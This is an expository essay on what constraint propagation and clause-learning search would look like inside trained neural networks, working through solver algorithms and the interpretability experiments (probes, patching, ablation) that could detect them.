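# What constraint-based reasoning inside a neural network would look like to an interpretability researcher

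## Listing candidates and pruning with constraints

Constraint-based reasoning means using the rules of a problem to rule out possibilities before any complete answer exists. A Sudoku player does this when crossing a digit off a cell because the row already holds that digit, and programmers have long used the same idea in scheduling and circuit-checking software. Neural networks can also learn to solve such puzzles, but they learn from examples, so nobody has written down the method they use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, want to identify that method. A network might propose complete answers and test them, narrow down the possibilities, or do something with no familiar name. To tell these apart, researchers need some idea of what each would look like inside the network.

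### One timetable, solved twice

Section *4.1 Variables and Constraints* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence has a small scheduling problem that makes the difference easy to count. A robot has five deliveries to make, A to E, each at time 1, 2, 3 or 4. B cannot happen at time 3 or at the same time as A, C or D. C cannot happen at time 2 and must come before D. A and D must happen at the same time, and E must come before all the others.

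The five delivery times are the *variables*, which the solver has to decide. A variable's *options* are the values it is still allowed to take, as in "C could still be 3 or 4". The solver literature calls this set the variable's domain, and here each variable starts with four options. A *constraint* is a rule about which values a group of variables may take together. A *candidate solution*, such as a full timetable, gives every variable a value, whether or not those values obey the constraints. Options and candidate solutions are easy to confuse because interpretability papers that mention a "candidate set" usually mean the options.

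Much of the research uses an especially simple kind of constraint problem called SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of letters satisfies a formula. Each constraint in SAT is a *clause*, a list of true/false conditions (literals), at least one of which must hold. The delivery problem translates directly into SAT, with twenty letters standing for statements such as "A is at time 1". The rule that A and B must be at different times becomes four clauses, the first of which is "A is not at time 1, or B is not at time 1".

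The simplest way to solve the problem is enumeration, which means writing out the timetables one at a time and checking each. *4.2 Solving CSPs by Searching* notes that five deliveries with four possible times each give 4⁵ = 1,024 timetables (a CSP is a constraint satisfaction problem). In the book's order, which starts with every delivery at time 1 and changes E fastest, the only valid timetable is number 877. Fifteen deliveries would give about a billion timetables, and thirty would give about a billion billion.

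The other way works on the options. There are twenty at the start, and *4.3 Consistency Algorithms* removes them in roughly this order:

| Rule applied | Options removed | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| B is not at 3 | B=3 | 19 |
| C is not at 2 | C=2 | 18 |
| C before D | D=1 | 17 |
| E before C | C=1 | 16 |
| C before D | D=2, D=3 | 14 |
| C before D | C=4 | 13 |
| A same time as D | A=1, A=2, A=3 | 10 |
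| B differs from D | B=4 | 9 |
| E before B | B=1 | 8 |
| E before B | E=2, E=3, E=4 | 5 |

Five options remain, one per variable, and they are the answer: A=4, B=2, C=3, D=4, E=1. The first complete timetable the process produces is the correct one. Each step in the table involves one or two variables and compares at most sixteen pairs of values. This repeated removal is called propagation. It sometimes stalls before reaching an answer. The solver then has to guess a value, and better solvers record what went wrong if the guess fails.

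A solver can also fill in a timetable one delivery at a time and check the rules as it goes. Setting A and B both to 1 breaks a rule, so the solver can rule out 64 timetables without completing any of them. In a smaller problem from the textbook, where three variables must increase in size, this approach generates 8 complete assignments and tests 16 partial ones, while enumeration would test 64 complete ones. So a program can list some candidates in full and rule out the rest from partial assignments, and presumably a network can too.

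### Why a trained network might prune

The idea that learned planners could work this way owes a good deal to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. His LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) objected to a view of search that he kept hearing in conversation. He called it "babble and prune", meaning that the planner generates candidate plans, discards the poor ones, and repeats. (This pruning removes whole plans, rather than options as above.) People who held this view saw that such a search was inefficient and concluded that training would not produce search at all.

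Wentworth's counterexample is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper's calendar is tight, so they first look for an open slot, preferably at the end of the day because frozen food has to go straight home. There are a dozen stores around town, so the choice of store can wait. Once the time is fixed, the shopper picks whichever store is closest to the errands before and after. The shopper uses constraints to "rule out broad swaths of plan-space", taking the tight ones ("taut", in Wentworth's vocabulary) before the loose ones ("slack"), and never compares complete plans.

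In another essay, *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth explains why this order works. A single constraint usually involves only a few variables. For example, arriving an hour before take-off involves only the arrival time and the flight time. Solving for the hardest few constraints is therefore a small problem, and the easy ones can be handled later with adjustments. Someone who plans the hotels first, on a $1,000 budget with an $800 flight still to book, will have to plan them again. Wentworth calls temporarily dropping the easy constraints relaxation. In optimisation, the word also refers to a different algorithm, which lets variables take in-between values and reduces a total measure of constraint violation.

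Wentworth extends the argument from shoppers to networks by claiming that training favours compact solutions. A method that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so it takes up more of the space that training explores. A system that meets many kinds of problem will then do better with a few general pieces than with many special ones. Searching on a subproblem is the same sort of task as searching on the whole problem, which favours a single procedure that accepts any goal as input. Knowledge of constraints also carries over between goals, since a full calendar restricts a gym visit as much as a shopping trip. If that is right, a network should represent constraints in a form that stays the same when the goal changes, and a researcher could look for that form. But Wentworth gave no example of a trained network that does this, and the evidence from humans is mostly introspection.

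### The replies

Leon Lang asked in the comments whether using constraints really eliminates the need to generate candidates. A shopper can ask a computer which stores are open at six, but the computer still has to go through a database of stores. Wentworth agreed that generating candidates is fine for small problems, but said it scales badly with the number of dimensions, so most of the work is in reducing a big problem to small ones. The delivery table supports both points, since checking "E before C" means going through pairs of values. An interpretability researcher who finds a network enumerating values of one or two variables therefore can't tell from that alone which method the network uses. Only enumeration of whole solutions would be evidence against pruning.

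Another dispute, over what counts as search, affects what a researcher would look for. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Oliver Sourbut replied that this definition may include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, and preferred to reserve the term for processes that generate proposals and evaluate them. The ten steps above contain no proposals, so they hardly count as search by Sourbut's standard. A test based on that standard would come back negative on a network using these steps, even if the network solved the problem correctly.

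Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, found the essay persuasive overall but rejected the compactness step. He said that ordinary training favours weights that are small in magnitude, and such weights need not encode a short program. He added that a procedure that calls itself has an advantage only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly, and that the transformers behind today's language models mostly do not reuse weights this way.

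*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training programme's winter 2022 cohort, makes a fuller case for that last point. (Mesa-optimisation is optimisation that a trained network itself carries out.) It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who does little or no analysis and relies on habits shaped by years of slower analysis. A network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed number of steps, and if it needs the same step five times, it must learn that step five times, in five places. The essay predicts that such networks will instead learn a messy stack of heuristics, and that networks trained on small knapsack problems (choose the most valuable items under a weight limit), mazes or chess will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. One commenter disagreed about knapsack, and expected a network to learn the textbook algorithm whenever its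 number of layers exceeds the largest weight. The essay acknowledges that more recurrent architectures would reopen the question.

This objection seems stronger against tree search than against pruning, because each step in a tree search depends on the previous one, while constraints can be applied in parallel. If a network applies every rule in the delivery problem at once to the options left by the previous round, it settles all five variables in four rounds, which is well within the depth of an ordinary transformer. Newer theory also weakens the assumption that *n* layers allow only *n* steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction for depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. In this construction, a transformer with *k* layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Gradient-based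 training can reach the construction, given carefully chosen examples with the intermediate steps written out. This doesn't establish what networks learn from ordinary data, and the heuristics view remains a plausible alternative. In its extreme form, that view is one-shot prediction, where the network produces the whole answer in one pass from patterns it met in training, without intermediate deductions.

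### What a search for plans could miss

*Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, says researchers had "very little idea" which algorithms to expect. It agrees with Wentworth that a searcher may work in a space of constraints, in which case the things a network considers "may not map to solutions at all". A chess network, for example, might search through threats. Finding a serious threat rules out many plans, because every good plan has to deal with it, but the threat is not itself a move or a line of play. A researcher who looked inside that network for a list of scored plans would find none, and might report that it does not plan. That would be a serious mistake if the goal were to find out whether a system plans, or to change what it plans for.

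The essay also suggests a mixed possibility. Transformers often seem to reach a rough answer in early layers and refine it in later ones. A network could find which constraints the rough answer breaks, use those constraints to improve the answer, and repeat.

Looking for pruning carries a similar risk, because "options" and "propagation" are concepts that researchers bring with them, and a network may not use either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes taking a network apart to see what its pieces do from starting with a concept and looking for pieces that match. Its cautionary example is a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect and would not have thought to look for.

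### The parts of a network and the tools for reading them

Most of the networks here are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual description. The network turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information between positions. A head weighs the other positions it has access to, collects information from them and adds the result to its own position. A feedforward block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible output. In a transformer trained on delivery problems, with one position per delivery, a head that moved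 information from D's position to C's could be applying the rule that C comes before D.

A recurrent network has a *recurrent state* instead of a tall stack of layers. This state is a set of activations that the network updates with the same weights at every step, so it can learn one pruning step and repeat it as often as the problem needs.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from these internal activations, such as whether time 4 is still open for C. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. *Searching for Search* notes that probes that seem to find "king safety" inside the chess program AlphaZero might be reading something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. In constraint puzzles, the rules and the givens determine which options survive,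 so a powerful enough probe could work out the deductions itself instead of reading them from the network. Linear probes can also miss information stored in a non-linear form. For this reason, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which analyzes a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider, treats its linear probe results as a lower bound on what the network holds.

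The *logit lens* applies the output matrix to the residual stream after an early layer, which shows roughly what the network would answer if it skipped the remaining layers. If a network solves the delivery problem by pruning, the lens might show several times for C with similar scores, dropping out one after another in later layers. Uncertainty that fades with depth, without any pruning, could look much the same. The lens also expresses everything in terms of final outputs, so it could miss a record of which rule is tight.

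To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, the researcher has to intervene in its computation. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, defines *activation patching* as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. If an activation holds "C cannot be 2", moving it into a run on a puzzle without that rule should change the answer as the rule itself would, including for D and A if the deduction spreads. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. The jet study used ablation, patching, probes and the logit lens to identify a circuit (a group of components that together cause the behaviour) made up of six of the network's sixteen attention heads.

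Interventions can also mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a component can put the network in a state it never enters in normal use, and that later components sometimes make up for the loss. A small effect therefore does not prove that the component was idle. Each experiment also tests something narrower than the question it is meant to answer. If a linear probe finds no complete timetables, the network may still be building them in a form the probe cannot detect.

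## Constraint propagation and the traces it would leave

A person chose the order of the ten removals that solved the delivery timetable. A program needs a procedure to choose the order, and solver programmers mostly use unit propagation, which works on clauses, or arc consistency, which works on variables that may have more than two options. Both are simple enough that we can guess what their parts would look like inside a network.

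### Unit propagation

*Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes four states a clause can be in while a solver is still assigning truth values. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its literals is true, and unsatisfied if all of them are false. It is unit if all but one of its literals are false and the remaining one has no value yet. Otherwise it is unresolved. Only a unit clause allows a deduction, because its remaining literal has to be true. Unit propagation makes that deduction, checks whether other clauses have become unit, and repeats until no unit clauses remain or some clause is unsatisfied, which is a conflict.

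One of their examples has three clauses:

- p, or not s
- p, or r
- not r, or q, or s

Suppose the solver chooses to set s to false. This satisfies the first clause, but the other two still have two unset literals each, so the solver can't deduce anything yet. If it then chooses to set p to false, the second clause becomes unit, and the solver deduces that r is true. That makes "not r" false in the third clause, where s is already false, so the solver deduces that q is true.

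How much unit propagation deduces depends on how the rules are written as clauses. The direct translation of the delivery problem lists forbidden pairs. Unit propagation removes B=3 and C=2, which are each ruled out by a one-literal clause, and then stops with 18 options left because every other clause still has at least two unset literals. Another translation lists what each value needs, as in "if D is at 2, then C is at 1". For D=1 there is no earlier time for C, so the clause shrinks to "D is not at 1". Unit propagation on these clauses solves the whole timetable. A researcher who compared a network only with the first translation might think it was doing something more powerful than unit propagation, when it was just using the rules in another form.

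### Arc consistency

Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, built his algorithms on an operation called REVISE. It takes two variables that share a constraint and checks each possible value of the first. A value stays if the second variable still has a value compatible with it, known as its support. Otherwise, REVISE deletes it.

One pass over all the pairs isn't enough, because a later deletion can remove a support that an earlier check relied on. Mackworth's simplest algorithm, AC-1, repeats the whole pass until a pass changes nothing. AC-3 instead keeps a queue of checks, and after each deletion it adds back only those whose result might have changed.

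A small example from Bessiere (2006), in *Constraint Propagation*, has three variables, here u, v and w, which can each be 1, 2 or 3. The constraints are u = v and v < w. AC-3 could go through it like this:

1. It checks u against v, and v against u. Every option has a support, so nothing changes.
2. It checks v against w. No option of w is larger than 3, so v=3 goes. Since u depends on v, the check of u against v returns to the queue.
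3. It checks w against v. No option of v is smaller than 1, so w=1 goes. No other constraint involves w, so the queue gains nothing.
4. It checks u against v again. The only support for u=3 was v=3, so u=3 goes too, and the queue is empty.

Six of the nine options remain. A transformer would presumably look more like AC-1, since it has no need of a queue.

Another algorithm that Bessiere describes, AC-4, counts the supports for each option and deletes the option when its count reaches zero. With x ≤ y and values from 1 to 4, x=3 has two supports, y=3 and y=4. If y loses the value 3, AC-4 lowers that count to one. AC-3 instead rechecks all of x's options against y, which takes nine comparisons, eight of which it has made before. A network could use either algorithm, but only AC-4 would leave support counts that a probe could follow from layer to layer.

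Both kinds of propagation consider one rule at a time, so their results depend on what counts as one rule. In another of Bessiere's examples, three variables must all differ. Two of them can be only 2 or 3, while the third can be anything from 1 to 4. Checking the variables in pairs removes nothing, but treating the constraint as a single rule removes 2 and 3 from the third variable, because the other two must use those values. Sudoku players often make the same deduction.

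*Circuit Complexity and Decompositions of Global Constraints* (Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2009) proved that unit propagation cannot make every deduction of this sort if the number of clauses grows only polynomially with the number of variables. A set of clauses that small would exist only if there were also a polynomial-size monotone circuit for the same task, meaning one with AND and OR gates but no NOT. *On the expressive power of unit resolution* (2011) also links unit propagation to monotone circuits. This limit does not apply to neural networks, which can use negative weights to build a NOT. A network could therefore prune a whole Sudoku row in one operation, without any component that corresponds to a clause.

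### Shrinking, order and the fixed point

Bessiere and colleagues define a propagator, the procedure that prunes options for one constraint, by three properties. It never adds an option, running it again on its own output changes nothing, and it is monotone, meaning that starting with fewer options never leaves more at the end. The first property holds only between guesses, because a solver that withdraws a guess also restores the options it removed based on that guess.

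The order of the steps therefore does not affect the result. Apt proves this in *The Role of Commutativity in Constraint Propagation Algorithms* for a general class of procedures that includes AC-3. For option sets, suppose one run has removed a series of options and stopped, and another run stops with some of those options still present. Take the earliest removal in the first run that the second run did not make. Everything the first run removed before that point is also gone in the second run, so the option has no support there either. The second run should therefore have removed it before stopping.

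The order of the checks does affect the amount of work. In Apt's crossword example, the solver crosses words off a list for each slot. After checking slot 2 against slot 4 and then against slot 8, the solver needs to repeat the first check only if slot 4 has lost words in the meantime.

Two networks could therefore propagate through quite different intermediate states and still agree at the end. A network that doesn't match AC-3 step by step may still be propagating constraints, so it is fairer to compare the final option sets. Those sets are a fixed point, meaning another round of propagation leaves them unchanged, but they are not necessarily a solution. In the example with u, v and w, propagation stops while every variable still has two options.

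### A neuron that detects a forced value

A single neuron can detect a unit clause if its inputs show whether each letter is true, false or unset. Bessiere and colleagues use one such encoding in a proof. It gives each letter two signals, one for "forced to be true" and one for "forced to be false". If both signals are off, the letter is unset, and if both are on, there is a conflict.

Take a clause with *k* literals, of which *f* are false and *t* are true. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, adds its weighted inputs to a constant and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The neuron

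ReLU(*f* − *k* + 2 − *kt*)

then detects a forced value. For the clause "not r, or q, or s", *k* is 3:

| State of the clause | *f* | *t* | Sum before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three literals unset | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One false, two unset | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two false, one unset | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three false | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two false, one true | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

An output of 1 means the last literal has to be true, and an output of 2 means a conflict. The −*kt* term switches the neuron off once the clause is satisfied. A penalty of 1 per true literal would also be enough, so a trained network could do the same job with quite different weights. The neuron's responses across the five states are therefore better evidence of this computation than any particular weights.

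This neuron detects that some value is forced, but not which one. Identifying the value requires a neuron for each literal. Bessiere and colleagues replace a three-literal clause with three one-way rules, such as "if the first two literals are false, the third is true". One neuron implements each rule by adding the two "false" signals and subtracting 1.

The same approach works for arc consistency. If an active input means an option is still open, the neuron ReLU(1 − number of open supports) outputs 0 while any support remains and 1 when none remain. Its output can then suppress the unsupported option. In Sudoku, "this cell contains some digit" is a clause with nine literals. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports 91 neurons in a trained network that respond when a cell has one digit left.

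How options are coded also affects how a researcher should label the data for a probe. Bessiere and colleagues note that in the usual translation into SAT, an open option corresponds to an unset letter, which becomes true only when that option is the last one left. If a researcher labels every open option "true", the labels don't distinguish possible options from certain ones. A network might store the two separately, and the probe could then do badly even though the network represents both.

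### What separate option sets leave out

Three true/false variables x, y and z with the constraints x = y and y = z have two solutions, all true and all false. Each variable is true in one solution and false in the other, so propagation can't rule out either value for any variable. A list of each variable's possible values therefore still allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, six of which violate a constraint.

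More thorough pruning would not help. Bessiere points out that finding exactly which options occur in some solution is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), and that ordinary propagation only approximates this. In this example the approximation is exact, but the sets still don't record that the variables must agree, because that information is in the constraints. If x becomes true, one step of propagation sets y, and another sets z.

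Mackworth describes path consistency, a method between tracking each variable's options separately and tracking complete assignments. It stores which *pairs* of values two variables can take together, and combines existing restrictions to derive new ones. If x, y and z each have two possible values, it derives from x = y and y = z that x and z must also match, and crosses out two of their four pairs. Three such variables have 12 pairs, compared with 6 single options and 8 complete assignments. Thirty have 1,740 pairs, compared with 60 options and about a billion assignments. A network that represents a link between x and z might be storing pairs, with no complete solutions. A network that lists candidate solutions would also represent the link automatically, since x and z are equal in both remaining candidates.

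Experiments can partly answer whether trained networks tend to keep such links. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced jointly by five hidden processes. Representing beliefs about each process separately would take 10 dimensions, while representing joint beliefs about all five would take 242, because the dimensions add in the first case and multiply in the second. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, although the network had plenty of room for more. A joint representation would have needed 135.

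Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the input at random, which made the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. Keeping the beliefs separate now lost information that would have improved the predictions. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavier noise, they later used more dimensions because separate beliefs made their predictions less accurate. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds separate beliefs in transformers trained on sequences from two interacting agents, and shows that the networks' predictions depend on these beliefs.

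These were prediction tasks rather than puzzles, but they suggest that a researcher could measure how many dimensions a network's beliefs vary in. If x, y and z can each take two values, separate beliefs about them vary in three dimensions, and joint beliefs over the eight combinations vary in seven. The tasks also make separate option sets weaker evidence for propagation, because training may favour separate beliefs whatever the network does with them.

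*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a network's output treats each variable separately. The network chooses the digit for each Sudoku cell independently. It failed on 469 of 1,000 puzzles, and every failure was a full board that broke the rules. A conventional backtracking search, restricted to the network's top four digits for each blank, found the right board in 223 of those cases. In those 223, the right digits were available, but the output step could not coordinate them. The search enforced the rules itself, so its success doesn't show that the network had represented the links between cells.

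### Traces in representations and wiring

If a network propagates constraints, a probe should be able to read which options are still open partway through the computation. The reading should match what the deductions have established by that point, so a value that is eliminated only in the third round should still look open in the first. The network may organise its options by constraint group instead of by variable. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* finds that its network's geometry follows constraint groups. In Sudoku, tracking which cells in a row could hold a 5 is as useful as tracking which digits a cell could hold, and a probe trained only on cells could miss it. The main rival explanation is that the network has learned how likely each value is. Such a network would give impossible values low scores however it computed them, and a probe could turn those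 scores into options. Agreement with the intermediate stages is therefore better evidence of propagation than agreement with the final answer.

The network should also have components that apply the constraints. An attention head that applied "C before D", for example, would lower the score for C=4. Training can build these connections into the weights when the rules never change, as in Sudoku, but when the rules come with the problem, as in SAT, the network has to work out from the input which variables share a constraint. Other methods need much the same connections. A network that checks complete timetables also has to compare C with D. A relaxation also lowers the scores of values that clash, but it does so in proportion to the weight currently on the neighbouring variable's conflicting value, and it can raise them again later. A researcher can therefore learn more from what the component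 does to a particular value, and when, than from which positions it connects.

Forced-value detectors would be more specific, especially if they behave as in the table above. But a neuron that activates when a cell has one digit left may be responding to confidence. Near the end of the computation, a cell with one option left looks almost the same as a cell with a confident answer, and the neuron might only be sharpening the final score. If the network uses the neuron for propagation, its output should affect other variables, for example by ruling out the newly settled digit in the rest of the row. A detector in the last layer can't do that within the same pass.

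### Traces in the sequence of deductions

Between guesses, once the evidence is enough to rule out C=2, that option should stay ruled out in later layers. This is easy to confuse with ordinary growing confidence, and a transformer's residual stream tends to preserve what earlier layers wrote unless something cancels it. The monotone property gives a stronger prediction because it compares different problems. If a researcher adds a true clue to a puzzle, the options still open at each stage should be a subset of those open at the same stage without the clue. A network that relies on learned patterns need not follow this pattern, since an extra clue could make the puzzle resemble a different group of training examples.

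The deductions should also come in a predictable order, though distance from the clues is only a rough guide to it. Mackworth describes one of his algorithms, AC-2, roughly as spreading outwards, with revisions moving away from a newly added variable one link at a time. But in the four parallel rounds that solve the delivery problem, C settles first, then D, then A and B together, and E last. E shares a constraint with every other variable, so it is only one link from each of them. It settles last because its final options depend on B, which depends on D, which depends on C.

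*On the speed of constraint propagation and the time complexity of arc consistency testing* (Berkholz and Verbitsky, 2013) analyses a more extreme case, known as Domino. The variables form a ring. Neighbours must be equal, except in one pair, where the second value must be one higher than the first. No solution exists, because going round the ring adds one. The constraint on that pair removes the lowest value from one variable, and the removal travels all the way round the ring before the next-lowest value can go. The highest values are removed in the same way, in the other direction. With ten variables and nine values, no two variables are more than five links apart, yet it takes at least 40 rounds to find the contradiction. If the constraint graph is a tree, with no rings, the number of rounds is always less than twice the number of variables.

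So a researcher should order deductions by how many earlier ones they depend on. *The Propagation Depth of Local Consistency* (Berkholz, 2014) shows that these chains of deductions can be even longer for path consistency and stronger forms of consistency, and that parallel processing cannot shorten them. Difficulty is a confounder, because variables with long chains behind them tend to be hard for any method. A network that gradually improves a rough guess would probably also get them right last. Domino-like problems help by separating chain length from distance in the graph, but a researcher would also need to match problems for overall difficulty.

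At the end of propagation, the state should stop changing. This is easy to check in a recurrent network by running it for longer than usual. In a transformer it may be visible only on easy problems, where the last few layers should leave the options unchanged. Other processes also reach a stable state, though. A relaxation stops when no small change reduces the total violation, and a network can be trained to hold any answer steady once it has one. Problems that propagation cannot finish are more distinctive. Given x = y and y = z with no other clue, a network that only propagates should stop with both options open for each variable. A relaxation may also stay between true and false here, so a few such cases are not enough to tell the two apart. Training usually requires an answer for every variable, so the output could look complete even when the internal state is not.

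Finally, if a network is propagating constraints, researchers should find no complete plans before the end, and no scores for such plans. This is the weakest of the traces taken alone, since probes can miss plans and one-shot prediction has no intermediate plans either. Finding a complete plan early would be more informative. Propagation doesn't produce a complete timetable until every variable has only one option left, so a full but wrong timetable that appeared halfway through the layers and was later replaced by another would be hard to explain as propagation.

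## Guesses, conflicts and learned clauses, and the traces they would leave

When propagation stalls, a solver has to guess a value and derive what follows. If the guess leads to a conflict, the solver has to undo it, and a good solver also identifies what caused the conflict. Each of these steps should leave traces that propagation alone would not.

### Going back one guess at a time

The classic method is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. As Marques-Silva and colleagues describe it, the solver picks an unset letter, guesses true or false, and runs unit propagation. It repeats this until every letter has a value or some clause is unsatisfied. An unsatisfied clause is a conflict, and the solver responds by undoing the latest guess and everything it has deduced since, then trying the other value. If it has already tried both values, it goes back one guess further. If both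 values of the first guess fail, the formula has no solution.

DPLL never tries the same series of guesses twice, so it always finishes. But it keeps no record of why a series failed. If three guesses fail because of the first and third, DPLL may later change the second and run into the same failure again.

Marques-Silva and Sakallah, in *GRASP*, added conflict analysis to backtracking search. This led to conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, in which the solver derives a new clause from each conflict and adds it to the formula. The new clause is a kind of *nogood*, a record that certain values can't all hold together. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves that CDCL can be exponentially faster than DPLL, which is backtracking search without clause learning, on a family of formulas about orderings.

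### One conflict in full

Take eight letters, x1 to x8, and six clauses, written here as rules:

- x1 implies x2
- x3 implies x4
- x4 implies x6
- x2 and x4 together imply x7
- x6 and x7 are not both true
- x5 or x8 is true

The solver guesses that x1, x5 and x3 are true, in that order. Each guess starts a new *decision level*, and a deduced value belongs to the level of the latest guess it depends on.

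| Level | Guess | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 is true | x2 is true |
| 2 | x5 is true | none |
| 3 | x3 is true | x4 is true, then x6 and x7 are true |

Since x6 and x7 can't both be true, this is a conflict. For every value it deduced, the solver has stored the clause that forced it, called the *antecedent*. It uses the antecedents to work backwards:

1. It starts from the broken clause, "not x6, or not x7".
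2. x7 is true because x2 and x4 are. Replacing "not x7" with these reasons gives "not x2, or not x4, or not x6".
3. x6 is true because x4 is. Replacing "not x6" gives "not x2, or not x4".

Each replacement is a resolution step, which combines two clauses, one containing a letter and the other its negation. The result follows from the original formula, so the solver can safely keep it. The solver stops at "not x2, or not x4" because x4 is now the only letter from level 3 in the clause. Every chain of deductions from the x3 guess to the conflict passes through x4, which makes x4 a *unique implication point*. It is called the first unique implication point because it is the closest to the conflict. One more step would replace x4 with the guess, x3, and give "not x2, or not x3".

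The solver then jumps back to level 1, the level of x2, the other variable in the learned clause. The jump undoes everything at levels 2 and 3, including the x5 guess, which had nothing to do with the conflict. x1 and x2 stay true. The learned clause now has only one literal left, so x4 must be false, and "x3 implies x4" makes x3 false as well. The solver can guess x5 again and then x6, which makes x7 false, and x8 can take either value.

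DPLL would have gone back only as far as x3 and set it to false. It could then guess that x4 is true, which leads straight to the same conflict.

### How much one failure rules out

Eight letters have 256 possible assignments. How many of them a failure excludes depends on what the solver records:

| Combination recorded as impossible | Assignments excluded |
|---|---|
| All seven values set at the time of the conflict | 2 |
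| The three guesses, x1, x5 and x3 | 32 |
| The two guesses responsible, x1 and x3 | 64 |
| x2 and x4 | 64 |

The learned clause "not x1, or not x3" excludes as many assignments as "not x2, or not x4", but it is less useful. If the solver later makes x1 false and guesses that x2 is true, the first clause is already satisfied, so it rules out nothing more, while the second still forces x4 to be false.

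None of the assignments excluded by the learned clause was a solution, since each breaks at least one of the six original clauses. The learned clause lets propagation rule them out sooner. If x2 is true, propagation with the original clauses leaves x4 undecided, but the learned clause immediately makes it false. In the other direction, the original clauses are enough. If x4 is true, then x6 is true, so x7 is false, so x2 is false. An experiment on a network should therefore set x2 and watch x4. Setting x4 and watching x2 would prove little, because a network that only propagates with the original clauses could pass that test.

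Solvers differ in what they do after learning a clause, so a researcher shouldn't expect one exact pattern. According to Marques-Silva and colleagues, GRASP stayed at the level of the conflict unless the new clause caused another one, so in this example it would have kept the x5 guess. The solver in *Chaff*, by Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, always jumped back, as most later solvers do. Many solvers also restart periodically, dropping all their guesses but keeping learned clauses. They also delete some learned clauses, usually long ones, because the number of clauses can grow exponentially with the number of letters. So a network that had forgotten an old conflict could still be learning from recent ones.

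### Traces inside a network

When the conflict occurs, x3 and x4 are both true, but the solver stores them differently, because x4 has an antecedent and x3 has none. A network that searches this way should also represent guesses differently from deductions, and researchers could train a probe to detect the difference. The probe might detect confidence instead, since a network may be less sure of its guesses. Researchers could check this by seeing how the probe groups x4. A measure of confidence would probably group it with x3, because x4 depends on that guess, whereas the solver's record groups it with x2, because both are deductions. In a language model's written reasoning, words such as "suppose" also mark guesses, so the probe has to distinguish guesses from deductions even when the wording is the same.

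A researcher could test the dependencies directly by deleting a guess from the network's activations. Deleting x3 should make x4, x6 and x7 open again and leave x1, x2 and x5 unchanged. Deleting x5 should leave every other value in place if the network tracks which values depend on which. If it keeps its guesses in a stack, as solvers do, deleting x5 might also remove x3, because x3 came later. The network has to run long enough after the deletion to recompute its deductions. Otherwise an old copy of x4 may survive in the residual stream, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that x4 never depended on x3.

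Propagation never restores an option, so an option that returns suggests that the network has withdrawn a guess. In the example, five letters become open at once, and two of them, x4 and x3, then take the opposite value. But a relaxation can also reverse values, as can any network whose later layers add new information. A reversal caused by a conflict should follow a state in which some clause has failed, and it should leave x1 and x2 unchanged.

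Conflict analysis would also send information in the opposite direction from propagation. During propagation, x4 affects x6 and x7, and after the conflict, the analysis has to trace x6 and x7 back to x4 and x2. Replacing the x5 guess with x8 should not change which variables the analysis identifies, because neither x5 nor x8 contributes to the conflict.

The learned clause itself would be the strongest evidence. Suppose the network reaches the conflict and later enters a branch where x1 is false and x2 is true. If it has learned the clause, it should rule out x4 there. In a control run that starts in the same branch without the earlier conflict, x4 should stay open. If the network used DPLL, or had stored only that x1, x5 and x3 failed together, x4 would stay open in both runs.

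### Where a network could keep a learned clause

Keeping a separate set of options for each variable can't capture a clause that links two variables, such as "not x2, or not x4". While x2 is true, the options for x4 can show that x4 is false. But if x2 later becomes false, true has to become an option for x4 again, and the set has no record of why it was removed. The network therefore has to store the clauses it learns somewhere else.

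A recurrent network could keep learned clauses in its recurrent state. To test this, a researcher could copy the state from a run that met the conflict into a run that did not, and see whether the second run then rules out x4 when x2 is true. Because the state has a fixed size, the network would have to discard some clauses, much as solvers do.

A language model can instead attend to earlier tokens. If it has written "x2 and x4 can't both be true", it can use that sentence like any rule in the prompt, and blocking attention to the sentence should remove the exclusion. If it has written out only the failed attempt, later positions have to work out the cause of the failure again, unless the activations at the earlier positions already contain it. Rewriting the text and blocking attention to those activations are therefore different experiments.

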